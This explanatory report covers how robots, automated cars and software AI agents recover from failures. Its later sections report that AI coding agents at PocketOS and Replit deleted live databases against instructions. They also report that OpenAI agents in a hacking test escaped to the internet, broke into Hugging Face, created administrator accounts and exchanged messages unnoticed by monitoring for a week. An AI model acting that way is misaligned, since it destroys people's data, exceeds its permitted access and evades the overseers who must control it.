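The new examples come from situations the robot actually gets into. Operators could stage failures instead, but Hu and colleagues warn that these may not resemble the failures the policy causes.

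Their method, RaC, changes what the person does in step 3. Suppose the robot is putting a shirt on a hanger and misses the collar. An operator using HG-DAgger would usually push the hanger in from wherever it is. Under RaC, the operator moves the arm back to a familiar position before inserting the hanger. The operator then ends the run, because the later steps would start from a situation the robot had not reached by itself.

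Backing away can be easier to learn than inserting the hanger, because many starting positions are acceptable and few final ones are. It also lets the robot try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *r* the chance that the robot backs away successfully after a failure. With up to three attempts, the chance of success is

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *p*)²*r*²

For *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9, this is about 0.89. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but a robot that cannot see a transparent lid will probably miss it all three times.

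### Results from robot arms

Hu and colleagues compared their shirt-hanging robot with two earlier systems:

| System | Training data for the task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | 5 hours of demonstrations, recoveries and corrections | 78.3% |
| ALOHA Unleashed | About 89 hours (5,345 demonstrations) | 75.0% |
| Seed GR-3 | 116 hours of demonstrations, plus images and text | About 63.6% |

RaC's figure comes from 60 trials, so its three-point lead over ALOHA Unleashed could easily be chance. The saving in data is the important result, although the systems used different robots in different laboratories. On the same robot, RaC was still at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations, and it also outperformed HG-DAgger. The five hours appear to exclude runs that the robot completed without help, even though those runs also went into the training data and somebody had to watch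 them.

Success also rose with the average number of recoveries in a successful run. But the policies with more recoveries came from later rounds and had trained on more data, so the recoveries may not explain the whole improvement.

*Recova* (2026) measures the benefit of training on corrections separately from the benefit of having recovery skills available during the task. Its four tasks were stacking rings, packing a pencil box and two tasks with mahjong tiles. Training on corrections raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and switching on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. The skills added 15 percentage points on each of the first two tasks, where one misplaced ring or pencil blocks everything that follows, and 5 points on each mahjong task.

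The robot also needed less help. While it was learning to draw a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With so few episodes, that last result is still consistent with a true takeover rate as high as 35%. In a later session with four robots, people controlled the arms for 11% of the total time, or about 6 of 56 robot-minutes.

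*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) started from 20 hours of demonstrations of three long two-handed tasks, and found that corrections improved performance more than further ordinary demonstrations did. Correction data were valuable in all three projects, but each project tested only a few tasks, in settings where a dropped object would not hurt anyone.

Developers can also create synthetic examples of failure. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a method that uses a generative model to turn a successful demonstration into a failure, then pairs the failure with a correction. Filters discard physically implausible results. The method is useful when real failures are expensive or dangerous, but the robot can learn only from failures that the model can generate.

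### A museum robot that asks for help

Outside a laboratory, the person nearest a robot is often an untrained stranger. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, studied Lindsey, a wheeled robot that gives tours of an archaeological museum in Lincoln, England. When Lindsey had a problem, it asked visitors to help, for example by pushing it slightly after a collision or dragging it away from an obstacle. For some problems, it asked them to fetch a member of staff.

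Between January 2019 and October 2022, the researchers recorded 11,325 failures. Half of these were visitors leaving or stopping a tour early, for which the robot had no recovery procedure. The others were these:

| Problem | Cases | Help worked | Help did not work | Nobody helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper hit something | 3,525 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Somebody pressed the emergency button | 340 | 49% | 0% | 51% |
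| Stuck near an obstacle | 1,631 | 43% | 23% | 33% |
| Lost track of its position | 121 | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Inside an area closed by staff | 44 | 0% | 34% | 66% |

People solved about 72% of these problems overall. Most of the cases involved the bumper, which needed only a push, and this heavily affects the figure. The researchers also counted any help with the bumper or the emergency button as successful, because it let the robot move immediately.

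Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that people helped more often when the request was easy to understand and carry out. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but releasing an emergency button is also easy, and visitors did it only half the time. Some may have thought that they shouldn't touch the button, or that somebody had pressed it for a good reason.

A robot can use such help as training data. In earlier work, members of the same team had Lindsey ask for a demonstration when it failed to find a way through, and learn a local manoeuvre from it. In tests of two situations where its navigation typically failed, Lindsey gradually became better at detecting those failures and recovering from them. Designers who want more of this help should probably keep the requests simple, since visitors rarely solved the harder problems.

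### What intervention logs leave out

An intervention log starts when a person touches the controls or answers a request. Like the logs of the warehouse robots, it omits whatever people did earlier to prevent failures. If an operator moves a cup away from the edge of the table before the arm arrives, the log records a success, and the robot learns nothing about cups near edges.

Logs also often lack the reason for a takeover. The operator may have noticed a loose grip, distrusted the arm's speed or wanted to finish sooner. The operator's movements can teach the robot how to correct a loose grip, but only an explanation from the operator can show what prompted the takeover. Asking for one after each run would take a few seconds.

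Teams differ in how much of a human-corrected run they use for training. Hu and colleagues use only the part under human control. *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a project on folding boxes and hanging jackets, compares that approach with training on complete runs. Its operators correct 60 runs per task in each of two rounds. Studying recovery requires the complete run, because the cue to recover usually comes before the human takes over.

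Finally, some takeovers are unnecessary. People take over when they expect a failure, and the takeover prevents anyone from finding out whether they were right. If the robot trains on many needless corrections, it may learn to back away from situations it could have handled.

Where failures are harmless, an experiment can measure how many takeovers are necessary. Suppose operators of a robot that handles plastic cups want to take over 200 times in a month. In 20 of those cases, chosen at random, they don't intervene, and the robot fails 8 times. About 40% of the takeovers were therefore necessary, though with only 20 cases the true share could be from about 19% to 64%.

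### What official reports collect

Nobody can run that experiment with a car approaching a pedestrian, so researchers depend more on the records that companies already keep. California used to require companies testing automated cars to report every *disengagement*, or any occasion when the automated mode switched off. These reports counted precautionary and routine takeovers together with serious ones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped the requirement because the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

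The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* makes most of the new reports compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect, which falls in the second half of the year. For test vehicles, they compare with the needs of a recovery study as follows:

| Report | What it contains | What a study of recovery would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a test driver after a system failure | Time, place, type of cause and a description in plain language | Takeovers that came before any system failure, and the cue the driver noticed |
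| Immobilised driverless car | Length of the stop, attempts to move the car, how it was finally moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle | Why the car stopped |
| Hard braking | Type of object, its distance and closing speed, and the speed lost | Gentle braking, and whether the braking was necessary |
| Collision | The full federal crash report; the department may also ask for sensor data from the previous 30 seconds | Similar events that ended without a collision |

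The new takeover reports should be easier to interpret than the old ones. A company must report a takeover after a system failure even if its simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened. But the reports no longer include takeovers in which a test driver acts before anything has malfunctioned.

The braking reports have a similar gap. They cover only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, and only braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s. No report is required when a car detects a pedestrian early and slows down gently, or when it never detects the pedestrian but the pedestrian gets out of the way. A low count can therefore mean good anticipation, easy roads or poor detection. Companies must also report their mileage, but mileage does not show how often the cars encountered pedestrians.

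Federal reporting covers only crashes. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that the current version, in effect since June 2025, removes some earlier requirements and does little about companies that underreport crashes.

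Very little can separate a crash from an event that nobody has to report. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to cross safely in front of the car. Walking that far takes about half a second at an ordinary pace.

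The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded her earlier path each time. When it finally recognised an emergency, it waited a second to check for a false alarm. The human operator had often been looking away from the road. These weaknesses would have existed even if Herzberg had crossed half a second sooner, but the long federal investigation that exposed them took place because she died.

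### The pedestrian who jumps clear

Some near misses are easy for a car to detect. Designers can set a safety margin around a known hazard, and the software can record every time the car enters the margin or has to brake and steer sharply.

Dietterich describes a case that this method misses. A car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car measures a gap of more than 2 metres and records that it met the requirement, although it would have come too close if the pedestrian had not reacted. Dietterich calls this a *counterfactual near miss*.

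Suppose a car 2 metres wide is travelling at 10 m/s, and a woman is in the middle of its path, 20 metres ahead. The car will reach her position in 2 seconds. She has been walking across at 1.2 m/s, but she sees the car and hurries on at an average of 2 m/s. She covers 4 metres in that time. She needs 1 metre to clear the side of the car, so it passes her with a gap of 3 metres. At her original pace she would have covered 2.4 metres, and the gap would have been 1.4 metres.

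To calculate that second gap, the software needs a causal model of how the car and the pedestrian affect each other. Dietterich proposes using the theory of causality developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He presents this as a subject for a doctoral thesis, not as a finished method. A simple version has two equations:

*S* = *h*(*C*, *U*)

*G* = *g*(*C*, *S*)

Here *C* is the car's motion, *S* is the pedestrian's speed and *G* is the smallest gap between them. *U* stands for facts that the sensors cannot measure directly, such as where she is going and whether she has seen the car. The software then works in three steps:

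1. It estimates *U* from the recording. If she turned her head and then sped up, she probably reacted to the car.
2. It replaces *S* with the speed she would have kept without reacting, and leaves *U* unchanged.
3. It simulates the rest of the encounter and calculates *G*. If *G* is below 2 metres, it records a counterfactual near miss.

Because *U* is uncertain, the software should repeat this with many plausible values and report a probability.

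The first step is difficult because people also hurry for other reasons. If the woman was running for a bus, she would have crossed just as fast without the car. Records of other crossings can help. Suppose 10% of pedestrians speed up halfway across when a car is approaching and 2% do so on an empty road. If the two groups are otherwise similar, about four in five of those who speed up in front of a car are reacting to it.

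The gap of 1.4 metres also depends on the assumption that she would have kept walking. If she had frozen instead, the car would have hit her unless it braked.

The third step therefore has to include the car's own software. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 13.3 metres to stop, so it can wait almost 0.7 seconds before responding. If the woman hurries after 0.3 seconds, the car may never need to brake, and engineers then can't tell from the recording whether it would have braked in time. They have to run the same version of the software in a simulation where she doesn't hurry. If it stops the simulated car safely, her reaction was helpful but not essential.

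A model that only predicts where pedestrians usually go is not enough. If people in the training data nearly always jump clear, the model will predict that this woman will too, and the encounter will look safe. A car that plans its route using these predictions could learn to keep driving towards people because they tend to get out of the way.

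## Does recovery work for software agents?

When software agents work on the user's own files, recovery is often easier than it is for robots, because a computer can restore a deleted file exactly. But agents also send emails, book hotels and move money through other companies' computers, and restoring the user's files does not reverse those actions.

### Which actions can an agent take back?

| Kind of action | What recovery can do | Examples |
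|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a file that has a saved copy; adding a calendar entry |
| Compensable | Offset the effect with another action, often at a cost | Overcharging a customer, who then gets a refund; booking a hotel room that has a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | Only limit further harm | Leaking a secret; sending money to a stranger's account |

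*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses these three classes to test how well agents recover. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats the middle class as reversible, though with drawbacks.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the action itself. Deleting a file is reversible only while a backup exists. A company can change a leaked password to prevent further use, but anyone who has already used it to read the company's documents still knows what they contain.

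### Checkpoints, trial runs and compensation

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a system's state, saved so that the system can return to it later. An agent needs checkpoints of both the files it works on and its *context*, which is the text of instructions, earlier actions and results that the language model uses to choose its next step.

In a *trial run*, the agent carries out its plan on a copy of the data, or runs each tool in a mode that lists the changes it would make without making them. This works well for files and databases, but less well for an airline's booking system, which the user cannot copy.

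A *compensating transaction* offsets an action that has already taken effect. In 1987, database researchers proposed the *saga*, a long job divided into steps, each with its own compensating transaction. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) credits Chang and Geng with bringing sagas to groups of language-model agents in 2025.

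### A booking that fails at step four

Suppose an agent has to arrange a visit to a client whose office is far from any railway station:

| Step | Action | Kind | After step 4 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a flight with free cancellation | Compensable | Cancel the flight (third) |
| 2 | Reserve a hotel room with a €30 cancellation fee | Compensable | Cancel the room and pay €30 (second) |
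| 3 | Add the trip to the traveller's calendar | Reversible | Delete the entry (first) |
| 4 | Reserve a rental car | Compensable | Nothing to cancel, because no car is available |
| 5 | Email the client to confirm the visit | Irreversible | Do not send the email |

The agent might first try another rental company. If no company has a car, it undoes its earlier steps in reverse order, from the calendar entry back to the flight, because a later booking may depend on an earlier one. The traveller loses €30, and the client never hears of the trip.

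The result would be worse if the agent had emailed the client first. A second email could correct the first, but the client might already have cancelled another meeting. Irreversible steps therefore belong at the end. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, enforces this order even if the agent calls its tools in a different one. It holds the email back, reports to the agent that the message is queued, and sends it only when the whole booking is ready to be finalized.

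Holding back irreversible steps helps less when there are two of them. If the agent also had to wire a deposit to the client's landlord, the email could go out and the transfer could then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no outside program can make two unrelated services either both act or both do nothing unless the services themselves support it.

Compensation can fail too. If each of the three compensating actions independently succeeds 98% of the time, all three succeed only about 94% of the time. If any of them fails, the program should tell a person which bookings are still open.

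A checkpoint alone would not be enough for this booking. Returning the agent to its state before step 1 erases its record of the flight and the room, but the airline and the hotel still have the reservations, so the agent may book both again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint led to double payments and unauthorised forwarding of mail. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that is no longer valid. For example, if a user approved one transfer of £500 and the agent has made it, a checkpoint from before the transfer still lists the approval as unused. The remedy is to keep the record of external actions and approvals outside the checkpoint, so that restoring the agent does not erase it.

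### When the confirmation never arrives

Step four can also fail in a way that is harder to recognise. The rental company reserves the car, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the agent. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived, and if it tries again, the traveller may get two cars.

Sah and colleagues tested this situation in 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. They ran each task twice under otherwise identical conditions, once normally and once with a lost confirmation, to distinguish failure to recover from failure to do the task at all. Two small open models, with three recovery methods, completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When agents simply retried, they duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

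More capable models did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79% of the normal runs, but when they simply retried after a lost confirmation, they recovered in only 21.5% of the cases they could normally complete. This suggests that the agent lacks information that better reasoning cannot supply. There were only 12 tasks, so the result does not show that these models are worse at recovery than the small models.

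The usual engineering solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If the server receives a second request with the same label, it does not carry out the action again. In the original test, only three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised these keys, and the two commercial models recovered in 33.2% of cases. When all 12 did, recovery rose to 97.2%, with no duplicated actions. The agents attached the same kind of label in both tests, so nearly all of the improvement came from the change to the services.

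Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. The researchers compared three moments on four of the tasks, again with the commercial models:

| Method | Before anything changed | Partway through the change | After the change, with the confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with keys, where services recognise them | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the current state, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

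Retrying is safe if nothing has happened yet, but it failed every time when a change was half-finished. Checking the current state first succeeded in only one of the four tasks with a half-finished change, a cloud deployment in which the agent could see the finished part and complete the rest. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and the method had no step for removing it. An agent therefore needs both a way to see a half-finished change and a permitted way to repair it. The checking method was added after the main experiment, so its results need confirmation.

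### What an undo facility adds

For work that stays within a set of files, an agent can have something close to a normal undo button. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built one that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list that summarises each step.
2. It writes a note on what it tried and why that failed.
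3. The software restores the files and the context to the chosen checkpoint.
4. The software adds the note to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

The researchers tested the undo facility on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering assignments, each with five to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has not met. With GPT-5.4, agents with the undo facility completed 87.8% of the assignments, compared with 62.2% for agents that could only continue from their current state.

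In one assignment, an agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files that included six deliberately damaged ones, which it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files with valid images. Without undo, the agent made new damaged files, but they differed from the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. Another agent restarted from the beginning after each failure, which restored the original files but erased its repairs. It never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. With undo, the agent went back to before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements. A trial run on copies of the six files would probably have revealed the wrong setting and made recovery unnecessary.

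Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but left the files unchanged, the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents with no undo. The restored context had no record of changes that were still in the files. Removing the note reduced the success rate to 51.2%, presumably because agents repeated their mistakes.

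The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an independent set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. That is about four tasks out of 89 and could be due to chance. MettleBench somewhat favours undo because its tasks often involve operations that the usual tools cannot reverse, though each task also has a solution that needs no undo. Agents in both tests also received a message when they had failed. An agent in real use may not, and the researchers acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to detect when it is stuck.

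AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot cancel a flight the agent has booked. Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on tasks that change records outside the agent, using τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at an online shop. They gave every action a 30% chance of a fault, well above the normal rate. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes. Replaying from a checkpoint did about the same, with 16, and the other methods completed at most two.

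The two leading methods differed when an action was irreversible. In 500 trials where the agent should not have sent an email, because the rest of the job had failed or changed, replaying from a checkpoint let 200 emails out. Compensation alone let out 400, because a sent email can't be undone. Atomix and two other methods, which all held the email back, let none out. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, Atomix let out 300. Atomix therefore protects reliably only if every tool is classified correctly and the agent can't act outside those tools.

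An undo facility can also interrupt work that was going well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others, and that adding a component that determines when to intervene raises the success rate. False alarms from a car's monitor cause the same problem.

### A company that lost its database

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it found that login details didn't match and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem.

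Reports differ on how PocketOS's data was restored. SC Media reported that Railway's team restored it within an hour. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a restoration from a three-month-old backup. Both may be true if PocketOS first used the old backup and Railway later recovered the newer data, but the reports do not establish this. According to Computing, the outage lasted 30 hours, so Railway's hour probably started when its engineers began the restoration, not when the agent deleted the data.

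Database engineers plan for such losses with two numbers. The *recovery point objective* is how much recent data a company can tolerate losing, and the *recovery time objective* is how long it can tolerate waiting for recovery. A three-month-old backup means a recovery point of three months, which is very poor for a business that takes bookings every day. *Always-On Agents* notes that research on agents' stored memory has not adopted these measures and has no shared test for comparing recovery methods.

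PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its database, so one deletion removed both. The backups could have restored a damaged record but not a lost volume. The deletion also took effect immediately, whereas some services wait before erasing data permanently. A delay of, say, 48 hours leaves time to reverse a deletion, whether or not the agent follows its instructions. Railway added further safeguards after the deletion.

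The instructions at PocketOS told the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked, but they were not enough to stop it. In an earlier, similar case in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during an announced freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

### Recovery starts at detection

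The deletion at PocketOS took its service offline, so the failure was hard to miss. Three months later, agents at OpenAI caused a failure that left the company's own products working normally, and OpenAI took much longer to discover it. The agents were taking part in an internal test of their hacking skills when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure:

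| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents gain access to the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion that it detected earlier in the week |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual internal activity |
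| 20 | OpenAI links the activity to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. About 700 agents took part, according to the research groups METR and Redwood Research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Yet OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test.

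The alert on 19 July was not about Hugging Face, and OpenAI writes that nothing connected it to the intrusion there at the time. Its staff found the link a day later, when they discovered Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Without the later activity that set off the alert, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the link. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

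After OpenAI found out, its staff acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. They also stopped the test and began rebuilding the affected systems. By then, Hugging Face had already detected the activity, stopped it on its own servers and begun containment, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. For several days, recovery therefore depended on Hugging Face, which could protect its own servers but could not switch off the agents.

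Hugging Face's losses came from all three classes of action. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company rebuilt the affected infrastructure, which restored the servers, and replaced the stolen login details. Replacing them compensates for the theft because the old ones no longer work. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the agents also accessed a limited set of internal data, and no later step can undo that.

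Late detection can also make a reversible action irreversible. Suppose a shop backs up its database every night and keeps each backup for seven days, and an agent enters wrong prices on 1 May. If somebody notices on 3 May, the shop can restore the backup from 30 April and re-enter two days of orders. If nobody notices until 10 May, every remaining backup contains the wrong prices. The shop then has to correct them one by one and refund the customers who paid too much, if it can still identify them.

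## How can recovery be tested, and what do rules require?

In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted part of a live database by mistake. The staff then found that the regular backup program had been failing because its version did not match the database's. The program had sent error messages, but the mail system had rejected them. GitLab restored a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for another purpose, and lost the data entered since.

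The fault in the backup had gone unnoticed because nobody had needed a backup. A fault in a robotaxi's spare steering motor or a drone's landing program can go unnoticed for the same reason.

### Why recovery is hard to test

A car uses its ordinary brakes hundreds of times a day, so a fault in them soon shows. A standby part can stay broken until an emergency. Let *λ* be the rate at which such a part fails and *T* the time between tests. If *λT* is small, the part fails in about *λT* of the intervals, on average halfway through, so the share of time in which it is broken without anyone knowing is about

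*λT*/2

If a spare steering motor fails once in ten years on average and is tested once a year, it has an undetected fault 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

Recovery also starts from states that engineers try to avoid. A drone's landing program may work perfectly from a level hover on a test field, but in an emergency it may have to land a drone that is tilted, falling and low on power.

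The fault that makes recovery necessary can also damage the means of recovery. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa and disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The designers had installed three so that the pilots could still steer if one failed. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached a runway, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. Tests that disabled one hydraulic system at a time would not have revealed that a single engine failure could disable all three.

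A recovery can pass every test and still be the wrong response. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the accidents to the requirements or to the hazard analysis behind them. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian fits this pattern. Investigators found no hardware or software failure, and the car pulled over as its designers intended, so it would have passed a test of whether it pulls over after a side impact.

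A new safety system can also create hazards when it fails. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay must then analyse that system too. Testers should therefore also trigger a recovery when nothing is wrong, to find out how much harm a false alarm would do.

### How many successful recoveries are enough?

By the rule of three, testers need about 300 successes in a row to claim with 95% confidence that a recovery fails less than 1% of the time. (The exact figure is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.) This assumes that the trials are independent. Each failure raises the number:

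| Failures during the test | Trials needed to claim a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

If engineers repair the cause of a failure, they have changed the system, and strictly they should start counting again.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a car's fallback fails in 0.1% of emergencies in good weather and 10% of those in heavy rain, and a fifth of real emergencies happen in heavy rain. The fallback's true failure rate is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%. If testers run all 300 trials in good weather, the fallback has a 74% chance of passing every trial, so they will probably claim a failure rate less than half the true one.

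Repeating a trial under the same conditions adds little evidence. If a simulator always gives the same result for each scenario, running 30 scenarios ten times each provides only 30 distinct trials. If all 30 succeed, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Ordinary test driving produces few recoveries. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company testing cars must drive at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial service. If a car has to fall back once every 5,000 miles, each phase includes about ten recoveries. Ten successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Collecting 300 recoveries on the road would take 1.5 million miles, so testers have to cause most of them deliberately.

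Even a proven failure rate of 1% may be too high. If each of 3,000 robotaxis falls back once a month, 30 recoveries will fail each month. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences, which could range from a blocked driveway to a death.

### Fault injection

In *fault injection*, engineers cause a fault on purpose and observe the response. They may do this on a test track, on a bench with the car's real computers, or in simulation. They can unplug a camera, crash a program, reduce brake pressure, or alter the numbers one component sends to another.

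A simple check can detect a camera that sends a black picture. A camera that keeps sending the same picture is harder to detect, because each frame looks normal. If all the pictures arrive 300 milliseconds late, every component still works, but a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 4.5 metres further along the road than its software calculates.

Engineers can learn more from a trial if, besides a pass or fail, they record whether the car detected the fault, how long detection took, how long the car then needed to reach an acceptable state, and where it stopped.

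Engineers also need to vary when they inject the fault. The software agents that tried to recover from interrupted business tasks did much worse when a change was half-finished than when nothing had happened yet. Similarly, a car may recover easily from losing a camera on an empty straight road but fail when it loses the same camera halfway through a left turn.

Testing 50 faults at 20 different moments in each of 10 traffic scenes takes 10,000 trials. If two different faults can occur together, the 50 faults form 1,225 pairs, and testing every pair takes 245,000 trials even if both faults always start at the same moment. No company can run that many trials on a track, so engineers have to choose which ones to run.

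Bloomfield and colleagues advise against assuming that components fail independently, and recommend using experimental data on correlated failures where possible. Testers can collect some of this data through fault injection, for example by lowering the voltage supplied to both the main computer and its backup, or by spraying mud over every sensor at the front of a car. They would probably learn more from shared causes like these than from random pairs of faults.

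The main limit of fault injection is that engineers can inject only faults they have thought of. They also use it mainly to test how a system handles broken parts, but a car can fail with every part working, for example by driving into wet concrete that looks like road.

### Simulation that starts in a dangerous state

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so to study recovery, engineers can start the simulation when the car is already in trouble, for example sliding on ice 20 metres from a junction. They then vary the speed, distance and tyre grip to find the states from which the fallback still succeeds. This checks the boundary of recoverable states that the car's monitor relies on, without endangering anyone.

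Engineers can easily overlook the car's memory in such a test. A real car enters a dangerous state with a memory of what came before, which may include a wrong estimate of where the pedestrian is. A simulated car that starts without that memory doesn't have those errors, so it may recover more easily. The Cruise software had largely lost track of the woman before the impact, so a simulation that started at the impact with her position correctly entered would have left out much of the problem. Engineers can avoid this by starting the simulation a few seconds earlier and injecting the errors that led to the dangerous state, or by loading the software's recorded memory along with the positions of the cars.

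The simulator may be wrong. If it assumes dry-road braking on a slippery road, for example, a fallback could pass the simulated test but end in a crash on the real road. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to justify what they use each simulation for and any changes they have to make to the driving system to run it in the simulator. They also want developers to establish confidence in both the modelled behaviour and the simulation software.

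### Disrupting a live service

Internet companies also test recovery on the systems their customers are using, a practice now called *chaos engineering*. Netflix made it well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Other servers should take over without viewers noticing.

A live test includes details that a test copy usually leaves out, such as an expired password, an old setting on one server or an alert that goes to somebody who has left the company. GitLab could have discovered its broken backups by trying to restore one every week.

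A robotaxi company can test recovery by cutting the data link of a few parked cars, then of cars driving on quiet streets at night with a safety driver on board. It cannot safely switch off random parts of cars in traffic. Before the test, it should decide when to stop and how to restore the link immediately.

Small tests may not reveal a problem that appears only at scale. In the earlier example of 2,000 cars, remote operators can clear 60 requests a minute and normally receive 40. Suppose testers make 50 of the cars ask for help every five minutes. The total rises to about 50 requests a minute, and the operators keep up. If 400 cars did the same, about 110 requests would arrive each minute and the backlog would grow by about 50 a minute. Similarly, Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages before the San Francisco blackout.

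### Drills with people

A company can test its operators at full scale without involving the cars by sending simulated requests to the operators' screens. It could replay the requests from a past blackout at twice the original rate and measure how long the operators take to answer. In a *tabletop exercise*, staff only talk through an emergency. This costs little and can reveal problems such as two teams each expecting the other to call the fire service, but it does not show how long the response would take.

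Bloomfield and colleagues recommend defining resilience requirements for the whole service first, and only then assigning them to components. For a robotaxi in front of a fire station, the service requirement might be that the exit is clear within three minutes. A drill can measure this from the firefighter's point of view:

| Step | Time in a hypothetical drill |
|---|---|
| The firefighter finds the telephone number on the car | 20 s |
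| The company answers | 30 s |
| They establish which car it is | 60 s |
| A remote agent checks the surroundings and gets the car to move away | 90 s |
| Total | 200 s |

The company answered promptly but missed the target by 20 seconds. The cheapest improvement in this case may be to paint a number in large digits on the car's roof and doors.

Announced drills are biased toward good results, because people who know the date will arrange to have enough staff. Unannounced drills are more realistic, but the fire service has to agree to them and they must not delay the response to a real emergency.

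A drill also gives little statistical evidence. A blackout that affects 829 cars lets a company study how each car behaves, but it tests the company's own response only once. A company would need 29 successful drills in a row to claim with 95% confidence that its response fails less than 10% of the time. At one drill a month, that would take nearly two and a half years, and the fleet and staff will have changed by then. Drills are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for proving that the failure rate is low.

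### What the engineering standards require

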